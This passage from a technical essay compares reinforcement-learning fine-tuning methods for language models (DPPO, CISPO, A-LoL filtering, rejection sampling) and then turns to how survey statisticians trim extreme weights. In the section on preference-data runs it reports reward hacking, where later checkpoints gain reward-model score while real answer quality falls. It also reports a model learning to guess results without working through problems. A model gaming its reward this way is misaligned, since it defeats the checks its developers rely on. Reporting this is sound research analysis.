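With a cap C of 3, a token with a ratio of 100 gets a weight of 3, whereas under PPO it would contribute nothing to the gradient if its advantage were positive. MiniMax set no lower bound on the weight and found Clip-Higher less effective in its setup. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes using CISPO to train later models, and *Regularized Score Centering* uses the same update for its version of truncated importance sampling. The drawback of a cap is that, unlike a mask, it never stops updates from pushing a token's probability further.

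Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), the method that Qi and colleagues propose, keeps PPO's mask but replaces the measure. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Compute how far the token's probability has moved, |π − μ|.
2. Check whether the update would move it further away. This is the case if the advantage is positive and the ratio above 1, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio below 1.
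3. Mask the token only if the update would move it further away and the distance already exceeds a threshold δ.

Yao and colleagues point out that this is the same as a ratio limit of 1 ± δ/μ, which widens as the behaviour probability μ falls. The table shows how far a token's probability can move under each rule before masking can begin, with δ = 0.15 for DPPO.

| Behaviour probability | PPO (0.8 to 1.2) | Clip-Higher (0.8 to 1.28) | DPPO (±0.15) |
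|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008–0.0012 | 0.0008–0.00128 | 0–0.151 |
| 0.01 | 0.008–0.012 | 0.008–0.0128 | 0–0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4–0.64 | 0.35–0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.792–1 | 0.792–1 | 0.84–1 |

DPPO gives the rarest token in the table a range nearly 400 times as wide as PPO's. It also removes the lower limit for every token below 0.15, so training can push such a token to zero. For the token at 0.99, DPPO is stricter than PPO and masks further decreases once the probability has fallen to 0.80. However, with the threshold of 0.2 that Qi and colleagues used in most of their larger runs, DPPO would still allow further decreases at 0.80.

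A theorem supports the new measure. The true improvement in expected reward is at least the improvement that token weights predict, minus 2ξT(T − 1)D², where ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, T the number of tokens and D the largest total variation distance at any position. The theorem explains why a limit should apply to the distance between distributions, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement at practical settings. With rewards between −1 and 1, 1,000 tokens and a distance of 0.15, the subtracted term is about 45,000, while expected reward can rise by at most 2. A second bound, based on the summed average distance, is tighter for long responses.

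Total variation isn't the only reasonable measure. The *KL divergence*, another common one, averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. Zhang, Kim and colleagues prove that changing a token's probability p by a small amount d produces a KL divergence of at least about

d² / (2p(1 − p))

so the same change counts about 25 times as much at a probability of 0.01 as at 0.5. Small changes to unlikely tokens are less negligible by this measure. Still, the practical difference seems to be modest. A version of DPPO with a KL threshold of 0.05 would also allow the rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 and mask further movement after the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, and it performed about as well as the other version.

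Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO plus Clip-Higher and with CISPO in five larger setups, using models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. DPPO learned faster and reached better final results on AIME problems. CISPO collapsed in one setup and GRPO in another.

### Two runs on preference data

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Qi and colleagues also used DPPO and GRPO to train Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on open-ended requests, with a ready-made reward model scoring the responses. They trained Gemma on UltraFeedback, a dataset with preference labels from AI. For Qwen, the main text lists HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, but the appendix lists UltraFeedback.

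DPPO raised the learned reward faster and further than GRPO with both models. For the Qwen model, the appendix gives rewards of 51.3 under DPPO and 36.7 under GRPO at step 150, and 70.3 and 45.2, respectively, at step 450. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. The length-corrected win rate on this test at step 150 was 80.9 per cent for DPPO and 77.1 per cent for GRPO, up from 59.4 per cent before training.

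Later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores. The researchers attribute this to *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score higher on the reward model without giving better answers. Looser limits on unlikely tokens can therefore also help a model exploit an imperfect reward faster. The results for the two runs are average reward and average win rate, which don't show whether DPPO served people with unusual preferences any better.

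### Later results in 2026

Several groups have since built on DPPO. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) adopts its rule unchanged. In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared DPPO with other methods, including their own, CPPO, on four models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on three years of AIME problems, at each run's best checkpoint.

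| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| CISPO | 28.8 | 11.9 | 29.6 | collapsed |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CISPO beat DPPO by at most a point on three of the four models and failed on the largest. Keeping a gradient for every token seems to work well while training is stable, but CISPO has nothing to stop the policy from drifting too far when training becomes unstable.

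CPPO makes DPPO's limit depend on a token's position and on the tokens before it. The limit is stricter at the start of a response, because an early token affects everything the model writes after it, and 25 per cent looser at the end. It also tightens when the preceding tokens have already drifted a long way. Two equally unlikely tokens can therefore have different influence depending on where they appear. Results got worse when the researchers assigned the same set of limits to random positions, so the order of the limits matters.

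Li, Wu and colleagues likewise limit the drift of all the text up to a token, and they widen the limit for text that was unlikely to begin with. In *EPIC*, their method scored a mean of 39.3 per cent on four mathematics tests, compared with 35.5 for DAPO, 32.8 for GSPO and 28.7 for GRPO, all averaged over three runs. The comparison doesn't include DPPO.

Yao and colleagues question the abrupt mask. DPPO gives a token its full gradient just inside the threshold and none just outside it. They multiply the gradient of an update that moves a token further away by

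1 − |π − μ|/δ

so its strength falls gradually, reaches zero at the threshold and reverses beyond it. If δ is 0.15, a token that has moved by 0.075 keeps half its gradient, and one that has moved by 0.30 gets a full-strength push back. This matched or beat the best alternative in all six of their setups. They also trained without any limit, which sometimes worked very well but led to a drop in performance in three of the six. In the clearest case, accuracy fell from 25 to 17 per cent.

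Another open question is how to tell whether an update moves the policy further away. DPPO measures distance differently but still determines the direction from the sampled token's ratio. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) proposes using the change in divergence instead.

The case for measuring probability instead of ratios is thus fairly good, but the papers supporting it are not all independent. Xiangxin Zhou is an author of the original DPPO paper and of the follow-ups by Mao and by Yao. The comparisons also rely mostly on mathematics problems and closely related Qwen models.

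### Unlikely tokens and unusual users

None of these experiments recorded who wrote each request or whose preferences the reward represented. Rare tokens don't necessarily correspond to rare users. "Wait" may be unlikely at a certain point in a proof, whoever asked for the proof. And if most people want a direct "yes" to some question while a minority wants a "no", but the model gives "no" a probability of 0.4, PPO treats it like any other fairly likely token. People who write in an uncommon dialect might receive more responses with unlikely tokens, but researchers would have to count masked tokens separately for each group of users to find out.

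## What dropping low-advantage examples removes

Clipping and masking mostly act on single tokens, but an advantage filter removes whole responses. Baheti and colleagues built such a filter into Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL, or A-LoL, which learns entirely from existing responses. The method treats each response as a single action with one reward and works as follows:

1. Train a reference model to imitate the responses in the dataset.
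2. Let the reference model answer the prompts in a small validation set, score its answers with a reward model, and fit a small extra network that predicts the score from the prompt. This prediction is the baseline.
3. Subtract the baseline from the reward of each training response to get its advantage.
4. Discard all responses with a negative advantage.
5. Sample the remaining responses in proportion to their advantages.
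6. Multiply each sampled response's gradient by its advantage and by its importance weight, after clipping the weight to a range around 1.

The published algorithm uses the advantage twice, in steps 5 and 6. A response with an advantage of 0.4 is sampled four times as often as one with an advantage of 0.1, and its advantage scales each update by four times as much. If the two responses have equal importance weights, the first has 16 times the influence of the second.

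For the assistant conversations, the validation set contained only 280 prompts, and the reference model answered each once. These 280 scores determined the baseline for about 143,000 training responses, so errors in the baseline probably put a fair number of responses on the wrong side of the threshold.

The clipping range was wide, from 0.1 to 1.9, but each weight applied to a whole response, and these weights varied even more widely. About 66 per cent of them were above the range and 23 per cent were below it, so only one response in nine kept its original weight. A version that weighted each token separately clipped 24 per cent of tokens. Training broke down without any clipping.

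### Which responses the filter discarded

The filter removed about 33 per cent of the preferred responses. A preferred response could fail because it only had to beat one alternative, and people had to pick one even when both were bad. To pass the filter, a response had to score at least as well as the reference model was expected to score on that prompt. On test conversations in which users tried to get harmful answers, the preferred responses and the reference model's own answers had the same average reward, 54.8 out of 100.

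Because A-LoL used only the preferred response from each conversation, discarding it also removed the user's request from this stage of training.

Baheti and colleagues read the 50 responses with the lowest advantages. They judged 26 unsafe, found inappropriate opinions in two more, and considered the other 22 poor. An automatic classifier flagged 118 of the lowest 1,000 as offensive. Those 1,000 are the clearest cases and make up only about 2 per cent of what the filter discarded. Responses just below the threshold, where a small scoring error can determine whether a response is kept, may be quite different.

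The examples in the paper's appendix show that the discarded material was mixed. One response, with a reward of 0.15 against a baseline of 0.93, explained how to hide peanut butter in the food of someone with a peanut allergy. Another answered a question about cold sores by asking what a cold sore was, which is harmless but useless. A third gave economic arguments for open borders after a user asked why Democrats want them. It had a reward of 0.09 against a baseline of 0.82, and the researchers labelled it "opinion". The score alone doesn't distinguish a badly written answer from one expressing a view that the reward model penalizes.

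Baheti and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward per response averages out disagreement between people. They report results by type of conversation but not by group of users or raters, so their experiments can't show whether some groups lost more responses than others.

The filter removed a similar share of examples from Reddit comments, where the reward was the sum of five automatic scores, including fluency, safety and engagement. It discarded 36 per cent of about 88,000 upvoted replies and 48 per cent of about 87,000 downvoted ones. A model trained on the remaining downvoted replies still reached an average reward of 3.14 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.15 of a model trained on upvoted ones. This is the best evidence that the filter can find useful examples in poor data, though the same automatic scores were used to select the replies and to evaluate the results.

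Whether a response passes the filter also depends on the other data in the set. Baheti and colleagues tested two sets of conversations based on Wikipedia: an older set with many replies that strayed from the source text, and a smaller set of corrected replies. The filter discarded 39 per cent of the older set and 10 per cent of the corrected one. When the sets were merged, it discarded 55 per cent, compared with the roughly 33 per cent it would have discarded if the same replies had failed. At least 19,000 or so replies must therefore have passed in their own set but failed in the merged one. Adding the corrected replies had made the reference model better than the one trained on the older set alone, which raised the baseline for many of the older replies.

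### Rewards and word variety

The table compares A-LoL with other methods on the assistant conversations. Plain imitation trains the model to reproduce all preferred responses. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. R-LoL keeps every preferred response and weights it by its reward instead of its advantage. The last column shows what share of the three-word sequences in a model's answers are distinct. Results for all trained models are averages of three runs.

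| Method | Average reward | Average length | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 44.7 | 51.1 | 40.4% |
| Plain imitation | 51.9 | 43.3 | 55.2% |
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 | 50.3% |
| R-LoL | 55.1 | 38.6 | 64.0% |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 | 65.7% |
| A-LoL with token weights | 57.6 | 40.1 | 72.7% |
| Preferred test responses | 50.3 | 46.7 | 77.3% |

A-LoL came close to DPO's reward with more varied wording, and it had slightly higher reward and variety than R-LoL, which doesn't filter the data. So dropping a third of the data didn't make the answers more repetitive. But R-LoL also lacks a baseline, so the filter may not fully explain the small difference between the two.

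Baheti and colleagues ran an ablation that gives a cleaner comparison. They sampled examples at random, once with all advantages intact and once with the negative ones set to zero. Removing the negative advantages raised validation reward, and sampling by advantage raised it further, but validation reward doesn't measure variety.

The table's measure of variety shows only how much the wording differs between prompts, because the models gave one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. A model could score well even if it gave the same answer every time it saw a given prompt. Longer texts also tend to repeat more sequences, which puts DPO at a disadvantage.

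### What the filter does to the objective

Dropping responses with negative advantages has the same effect on the gradient as replacing A with max(A, 0), apart from the overall scale. Write R for a response's reward and V for the baseline of its prompt. Then

max(A, 0) = max(R − V, 0) = max(R, V) − V

The baseline V drops out of the expected gradient when the weights are exact, so training with the filter amounts to training with the reward max(R, V), which raises every reward below V to V. A dangerous answer and a slightly dull one then get the same reward if both were originally below V.

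Discarded responses can still lose probability, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. Suppose the model has a separate score, or logit, for each possible response and converts these scores into probabilities. If F is the factor that multiplies each response's gradient, the expected gradient on the score of response k with fresh data is

π(k) · (F(k) − average of F)

If F is the advantage A, its average is zero, so every response with a positive advantage gains. If F is max(A, 0), its average is half the average absolute advantage, and a response gains only if its advantage exceeds that average.

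Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1. The baseline is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Gradient, all responses | Gradient, positives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, acceptable | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.06 | −0.012 |
| Bad | 0.3 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.12 | −0.036 |
| Rare, excellent | 0.1 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.06 | +0.048 |

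The average of max(A, 0) is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12. The common response has an advantage of only 0.1, so the filtered update pushes it down even though it is better than average. The bad response is pushed down less than a third as hard as it was before filtering. The rare response keeps most of its upward push because the reward model happens to score it highly. The filtered update would also push down a rare response with a small positive advantage.

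A-LoL uses the advantage twice, which makes the effect stronger. The factors become 0.01, 0 and 0.36, and the gradients are about −0.019, −0.013 and +0.032. The acceptable response's score now falls more than the bad one's. A-LoL has only one stored response per prompt, so this describes the average effect over many similar prompts.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

The result is different if every reward is either 0 or 1, as with automatically checked answers. If a share p of the answers to a prompt is correct, correct answers have an advantage of 1 − p and incorrect ones −p. The filter leaves only the correct ones, so

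max(A, 0) = (1 − p) · R

The expected gradient is then exactly 1 − p times the full gradient. If the common response in the example also had a reward of 1, p would be 0.7. The full gradients would be 0.18, −0.21 and 0.03. Filtering would multiply each by 0.3, giving 0.054, −0.063 and 0.009, so both correct responses would still gain.

With fresh data and right-or-wrong rewards, the filter changes only how much each prompt counts. A prompt the model solves 90 per cent of the time keeps a tenth of its gradient, while one it solves 10 per cent of the time keeps nine tenths. Training pushes against acceptable responses only when rewards are graded, such as those from a reward model trained on human preferences.

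This equality holds only on average, and individual batches can differ a lot. Suppose a batch contains the common correct answer and a wrong one, but not the rare correct answer. A positives-only update raises the probability of the common answer and lowers that of every other answer, including the rare one. Keeping the wrong answer would partly undo this, because lowering its probability raises all the others. Clipping and repeated updates on the same batch can also make positives-only training behave differently.

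### Training on only the better or worse answers

In experiments with checked answers, variety fell when the wrong ones were left out. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on only correct answers, only incorrect answers, or both. In a model that already produced long chains of reasoning, training on only correct answers quickly lowered entropy and shortened responses, while training on only incorrect answers kept entropy higher and lengthened responses. Both methods made this model worse at reasoning, although the run on incorrect answers did better on validation problems.

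They also compared short token sequences in new responses with those in earlier ones. Models trained on correct answers reused the most sequences from earlier correct responses, while models trained on incorrect answers produced the most sequences that had not appeared before. Models trained on both fell in between.

More new sequences don't always mean better reasoning. One of the other models eventually produced garbled text when trained only on incorrect answers, and learned to guess the result without working through the problem when trained only on correct ones. A third model, which specialised in mathematics, improved with either kind of data but more with both. When Tang and colleagues varied the balance for this model, it did best on validation problems when correct answers counted half as much as incorrect ones.

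The effect also depended on which tokens in the wrong answers the training penalised most. Entropy rose when the penalties were stronger on tokens to which the model gave a high probability, and fell when they were stronger on low-probability tokens. Training on wrong answers therefore seems to preserve variety by reducing the probability of mistakes the model was likely to make.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *EAPO* with graded rewards, which is closer to what A-LoL does. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended medical questions and split the responses to each question at their mean reward. Training only on responses at or above the mean again made the entropy fall quickly. On one test set, it led to a higher score from a language-model judge than training on all responses (0.783 versus 0.649), but less word overlap with the reference answers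 (0.147 versus 0.186). On the other test set, both scores were slightly lower than with training on all responses.

Zeng and colleagues interpret the lower overlap as a loss of diversity, which is doubtful because overlap measures how close an answer is to a fixed one, and a model that always gave the same good answer could score highly. They got the best overall balance by giving below-average responses five times the weight of the others, with an overlap of 0.337 on the second test set. Ordinary GRPO scored 0.312 in one table and 0.301 in another on the same set, so small differences in these results probably mean little.

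### Which wrong answers to keep

A filter can also discard only some of the wrong answers. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics using half the responses in each batch. They ranked responses by the total entropy of the most uncertain 0.5 per cent of their tokens. A high total usually means that the model could have continued differently at many points in the response. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests.

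| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 18.34% |
| Random half | Random half | 17.51% |
| Random half | Lowest-ranked half | 17.39% |
| Highest-ranked half | Random half | 19.26% |
| Highest-ranked half | Lowest-ranked half | 17.28% |

When the correct answers were highly ranked, narrowing the pool of incorrect ones lowered performance by about two points. When the correct answers were chosen at random, the drop was only 0.12 points, too little to support a general rule. The researchers conclude that a model needs varied mistakes in its training data. But low-ranked answers may also be shorter or simpler, so reduced variety may not explain the loss in the first comparison. Every version of the experiment kept some wrong answers, so it doesn't test a filter that removes them all.

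### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to train only on good answers. A model generates several responses, a check rejects the bad ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. With right-or-wrong rewards and fresh samples, rejection sampling has the same expected gradient as a method with a baseline, but its gradient estimates are usually noisier.

Song and colleagues compared a rejection-sampling variant with their own method in experiments with answers revised after a written critique. The variant imitated only correct second answers, while their own method used the success rate of first answers as the baseline. If 40 per cent of first answers are correct, their method gives a correct second answer an advantage of +0.6 and an incorrect one −0.4, whereas rejection sampling gives them weights of 1 and 0.

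Rejection sampling did worse on both logic puzzles and competition mathematics. The researchers attribute this to the missing contribution from incorrect answers, but the baseline also changes how much correct answers count. Once the model gets every first answer right, the baseline is 1 and correct second answers no longer affect training, whereas rejection sampling still trains on them at full weight. The second answers also come from a model that has read a critique, so the two methods no longer have the same expected gradient. The comparison therefore shows that a baseline is useful, but not how much of the gain comes from keeping the wrong answers.

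Li and colleagues' study of data selection also covers rejection sampling, where losing whole prompts seems to matter. They generated 32 responses to each mathematics question and kept the correct ones. Training on up to two randomly chosen correct responses per question gave an average accuracy of 28.9 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent for the same total number chosen at random from all correct responses. Choosing from the whole pool favours questions with many correct responses and can leave out others entirely. With eight responses generated per question, the gap shrank to about one percentage point. A-LoL carries a similar risk because it has only one response per prompt, so dropping that response removes the prompt from training.

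Some filtering helped in this study, evidently because some examples were worse than none. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of worked solutions, discarding the lowest-ranked 20 per cent raised the average mathematics score from 31.8 to 34.6 per cent. Training on only that lowest 20 per cent gave a score of 11.8 per cent, compared with 23.9 per cent for a random 20 per cent.

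### Removing half the responses without filtering on reward

The number of discarded responses is a poor measure of the damage. In *CARM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) masked more than half of all responses and got better results. Their rule compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated the response. It averages the absolute logarithms of these ratios and masks the response if the average exceeds a small threshold. Without the absolute values, a ratio of 10 and a ratio of 0.1 would cancel.

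In GRPO training on mathematics, the rule masked 54.5 per cent of responses for a model with 4 billion parameters and 52.3 per cent for one with 9 billion. Compared with GRPO without a response mask, average accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 50.8 to 70.4 per cent for the smaller model and from 70.4 to 77.5 per cent for the larger one. Another method masked even more responses but did less well, so masking more wasn't better in itself.

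This rule selects responses by how much the policy has drifted, so it can remove both good and bad answers. Zhang and colleagues also tried masking only the drifted responses with negative advantages. With the larger model, this one-sided rule reached 60.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.6 per cent for the two-sided rule in the same test. It also scored about ten points below the earlier run without a response mask. One likely reason is that it kept outdated correct answers in the update while removing the wrong answers that would have balanced them.

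The model also kept generating new responses to later prompts, so masking one response didn't permanently remove that type of answer from the data.

### Keeping the odds between correct answers

A filter can remove every wrong answer and still preserve the variety among correct ones. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) starts from the distribution you get by removing a model's wrong answers and rescaling the remaining probabilities. If the model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.3, the target probabilities for the correct answers are 0.857 and 0.143, which keeps their odds at 6 to 1.

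Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't preserve these odds. In the earlier example with right-or-wrong rewards, the common correct answer had a gradient of 0.18 and the rare one 0.03, so the odds shifted further toward the common one. The filter only shrank both gradients by the same factor. In such a case, most of the loss of variety would happen even without the filter.

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss to the divergence that training minimises, which measures the model's distance from a target distribution. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the original model uses a divergence that averages over the model's own answers, so neglecting a correct answer the model rarely gives barely increases it. Averaging over the target distribution instead makes the divergence rise much more when the model neglects such answers. Their method has a setting, α, that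 moves between the two, with values near 1 behaving like ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose training has moved the model's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05 for the two correct answers and 0.05 for the wrong one. With α = 0.25, the method gives each answer a training reward of (target probability / current probability)^0.75 − 1, up to a cap. The reward is about −0.04 for the common correct answer, +1.20 for the rare one and −1 for the wrong one, so the update now favours the rare correct answer.

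They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The training set had about 10,000 problems, and the test set had 200. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. GRPO without a penalty for leaving the original model had a much higher pass@1 than the starting model, but the starting model overtook it at 16 attempts. With α = 0.25, the new method had the highest pass@256 of any method tested and still improved pass@1. With α = 0.999, its pass@1 roughly matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

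The result shows, for one model and one type of task, that a target containing only correct answers can preserve coverage if the training rule protects rare correct answers. It doesn't show that discarding wrong answers is harmless, because the method filters wrong proofs out of the target but still uses them in training, with a reward of −1.

### Why the results differ

The quality of the labels explains part of the disagreement. A-LoL's discarded examples were responses that one person had preferred and a reward model had scored poorly. Training the model to make them less likely could suppress good answers whenever the reward model was wrong, so ignoring them may be safer. A failed proof, however, is known to be wrong, and it comes from the model itself and shows a mistake the model currently makes.

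Fixed data makes negative examples riskier in another way. With fresh samples, an answer that the model stops giving also disappears from the batches. A stored answer stays in the data, but with exact importance weights, its weight approaches zero as it becomes unlikely, so the push against it fades. A-LoL's clipping keeps the weight at 0.1 or more, so a stored response with a negative advantage would keep pushing the parameters long after it had become very unlikely. The filter avoids this problem, which clipping creates, and this may be one reason it helped in A-LoL's ablation.

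The studies also measure diversity differently. Baheti and colleagues measured distinct word sequences across prompts, which can stay high even when each prompt has only one likely answer. Entropy better reflects the variety of answers to a single prompt, but it also rises when a model starts producing nonsense. Pass@256 ignores nonsense because it counts only correct answers, but it gives a model the same credit for finding one correct answer as for finding several different ones. For open-ended requests, where different answers may suit different people, a more useful test would be to sample many responses to the same prompt before and after filtering and compare which acceptable ones remain.

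## How survey statisticians cap extreme weights

Survey statisticians have capped extreme weights since at least the 1970s. They can test the practice more directly than developers of language models can. They draw many samples from a population whose true average they know and measure how far each estimate is from that average.

A *survey weight* is the number of people in the population that one respondent stands for. Suppose a survey selects a woman with probability 1/200, so her weight starts at 200. If only half of the selected people like her respond, statisticians double her weight to 400. If the weights of all respondents of her age and sex then add up to 8,000, but the census counts 10,000 such people, statisticians multiply her weight by 1.25, to 500. This last step is called *post-stratification*. *Changes to the sample design and weighting methods* describes the same three steps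 for a survey of people with HIV.

The standard estimate of a population total, named after Horvitz and Thompson, multiplies each respondent's answer y by the weight and adds up the results:

T = Σ w · y, with w = 1 / (probability of selection)

If the selection probabilities are correct, this estimate is unbiased for any survey question. Dividing T by the population size or by the sum of the weights gives an average.

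A post-stratification weight can be written as a group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. A group with 20 per cent of the population but 4 per cent of the respondents gets a weight of 5. An importance weight has the same form, a target probability divided by a sampling probability, but in fine-tuning it corrects for which text a model produced rather than for who is in the survey data.

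*Weight Adjustment Methods and Their Impact on Sample-Based Inference* (Henry, 2011) reports that weights in a US health survey from 2005–2006 ranged from 1,225 to 152,162. Some variation in survey weights is planned, as when a survey deliberately includes more people from one group, and some is accidental. Henry cites an estimate that businesses given far too much weight because their size was recorded wrongly made up 20 to 30 per cent of one estimated total.

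Full weights remove bias but can add so much noise that the total error grows. In *Bayesian weight trimming for generalized linear regression models*, Elliott expects this mainly when the sample is small, selection probabilities vary widely, or selection is almost unrelated to the outcome once the statistical model is taken into account.

### Rules for choosing a cut-off

*Trimming* lowers very large weights to a cut-off but keeps the respondents. Suppose a survey has 100 respondents: 30 with weight 1, 40 with weight 2, 28 with weight 3 and two with weight 28. The two largest weights make up 22 per cent of the total of 250. The common rules for setting the cut-off give quite different values.

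| Rule | Cut-off in the example |
|---|---|
| 3 × median | 6 |
| 3 × mean | 7.5 |
| Median + 4 interquartile ranges | 10 |
| Median + 5 interquartile ranges | 12 |
| Weight distribution, first round | about 14 |
| NAEP rule, first round | 14.2 |

The interquartile range is the difference between the weight three quarters of the way up the ordered list and the weight one quarter of the way up, here 3 − 1 = 2. A few extreme weights barely affect it.

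The NAEP rule comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US programme of school tests. Its cut-off is

√(c · Σw² / n)

where n is the number of respondents and c is usually 10. The statistician lowers every weight above the cut-off, spreads the excess over the other respondents, and calculates a new cut-off from the new weights. This continues until no weight is above the cut-off, which in the example settles at about 8.9.

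The statistician Frank Potter proposed the weight-distribution rule, which assumes that selection probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

1. Fit the distribution to the mean and variance of the weights.
2. Find the value that a weight should exceed with a probability of only 1 per cent.
3. Lower all weights above this value and spread the excess.
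4. Refit the distribution and repeat, about ten times.

These rules look only at the weights. Potter also described one that uses the answers. It tries many cut-offs and picks the one with the lowest estimated mean squared error. Chen, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates*, give the estimate as

(T_c − T)² − var(T) + 2 cov(T, T_c)

where T is the fully weighted total and T_c the total with cut-off c. The squared difference alone would overstate the bias, because T and T_c also differ by chance, and the other two terms correct for this. The best cut-off depends on the question, so a survey with many questions needs a compromise. As Henry describes it, Potter ranked 20 cut-offs by their error on each of several variables and chose the one with the best average rank.

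In practice, most surveys cap weights at a simple multiple of the mean or median weight. Van de Kerckhove, Mohadjer and Krenzke, in *A Weight Trimming Approach to Achieve a Comparable Increase to Bias*, looked up the trimming rules of several large surveys. The European Social Survey used four times the mean. NAEP had moved to 3.5 times the median for pupils in public schools and 4.5 times for those in private schools. The documentation of four of the surveys gave no reason for choosing one method over another. More recent choices vary just as much. *Developing survey weights to ensure representativeness in a national, matched cohort study* caps weights at the median plus three interquartile ranges, while *Health estimate differences between six independent web surveys* caps them at 10.

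Van de Kerckhove and her colleagues wanted a rule for an international test of adult skills that would not trim the weights of far more people in some countries than in others. They set the cut-off at 3.5 times the median weight, multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so it rises when the weights vary more. If a country had deliberately sampled some groups at a higher rate, they trimmed weights within each group separately, because some weights are then large by design.

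### Where the excess goes

With a cut-off of 7.5, the two respondents with the largest weights in the example lose 20.5 each, or 41 together. To keep the total at 250, the statistician multiplies the other 98 weights by (250 − 15)/194, or about 1.21. The two respondents' share of the total falls from 22 to 6 per cent, and everyone else gains influence.

Some surveys instead multiply all the weights, including the trimmed ones, by one factor. In the example, this would raise the two trimmed weights from 7.5 to about 9, back above the cut-off. Others adjust the weights to match the census totals again. Chen and colleagues also describe a harsher practice, in which statistical agencies lower an influential respondent's weight to 1 and distribute the rest of that weight among other respondents. This tends to produce large biases.

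When only the untrimmed respondents receive the excess, the weighted average changes by exactly

(excess / total weight) × (average answer of the untrimmed − average answer of the trimmed)

where each trimmed respondent counts in proportion to the weight lost. Suppose half of the other 98 respondents, by weight, answer yes and the two heaviest both answer no. The full weights give 38.8 per cent yes, and the trimmed ones give 47 per cent. The difference of 8.2 points is 41/250 times 50 points. If one of the two had answered yes and the other no, trimming would have changed nothing. The weights are the same in both cases, so looking at the weights alone can't reveal how much bias a cut-off causes.

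### Repeated samples of census tracts

In *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, Potter and Zheng tested four of the rules on 72,516 US census tracts, small areas for which they knew the true values. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 tracts each. A tract's chance of selection was proportional to its population, so tracts with few people had large weights. The average weight was about 73, but the largest weight in a sample averaged 526 and reached 12,864 in one case.

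All four rules reduced the average design effect from 1.35 to between 1.21 and 1.23, although they trimmed at most 12 of the 1,000 weights. Their effect on the estimates depended on the variable. The table shows the average change compared with full weights and the range across the four rules.

| Variable | Correlation with the weight | Change in variance | Change in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
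| People aged 45–64 | −0.67 | +0.9 to +1.9% | +203 to +299% |
| People aged 65 or older | −0.41 | +0.7 to +1.1% | +35 to +51% |
| Median household income | −0.14 | −3.3 to −5.0% | −3.1 to −4.3% |
| Median house value | −0.05 | −2.1 to −3.8% | −1.9 to −3.4% |
| Unemployed people | +0.12 | −7.3 to −11.8% | −6.8 to −10.0% |

Trimming reduced the error by up to a tenth for the three variables that were almost unrelated to the weights. It roughly tripled or quadrupled the error for the number of people aged 45 to 64, even though the bias was less than 1 per cent of the true value.

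A tract with twice as many residents usually has about twice as many people aged 45 to 64 but half the weight, so the product w · y is similar for every tract and the estimate hardly varies between samples. If y were exactly proportional to the selection probability, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would have no variance, however unequal the weights. Trimming makes the products less equal and introduces bias, and even a small bias is large compared with the random error. It also makes the confidence intervals unreliable. For this variable, 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 94.7 per cent of samples with full weights, but in only 82.6 per cent with a cut-off at the median plus four interquartile ranges.

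So the design effect fell for all five variables, but the actual error rose for two of them. A developer who judges a clipping rule only by the effective sample size could likewise miss an increase in error.

The test also showed that an extreme weight raises its own NAEP cut-off, because it increases the average squared weight. In the sample with the weight of 12,864, the cut-off was 1,312, about five times its usual level. Potter and Zheng calculated each cut-off only once, and repeating the calculation would have lowered this one. The cut-offs based on the interquartile range stayed almost the same in all 1,000 samples.

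### Ten estimators and 23 populations

Chen and colleagues varied the link between weight and outcome more systematically. They created 23 kinds of artificial population, each with 20,000 members, and drew samples of 200. For most populations, the chance of selection was proportional to a size variable. The outcome was unrelated to size in some populations, and in others it rose with size along a straight line or a curve. Several populations also had outliers. The researchers compared ten estimators, including one that trimmed weights at three times the mean and repeated the calculation until the weights stopped changing.

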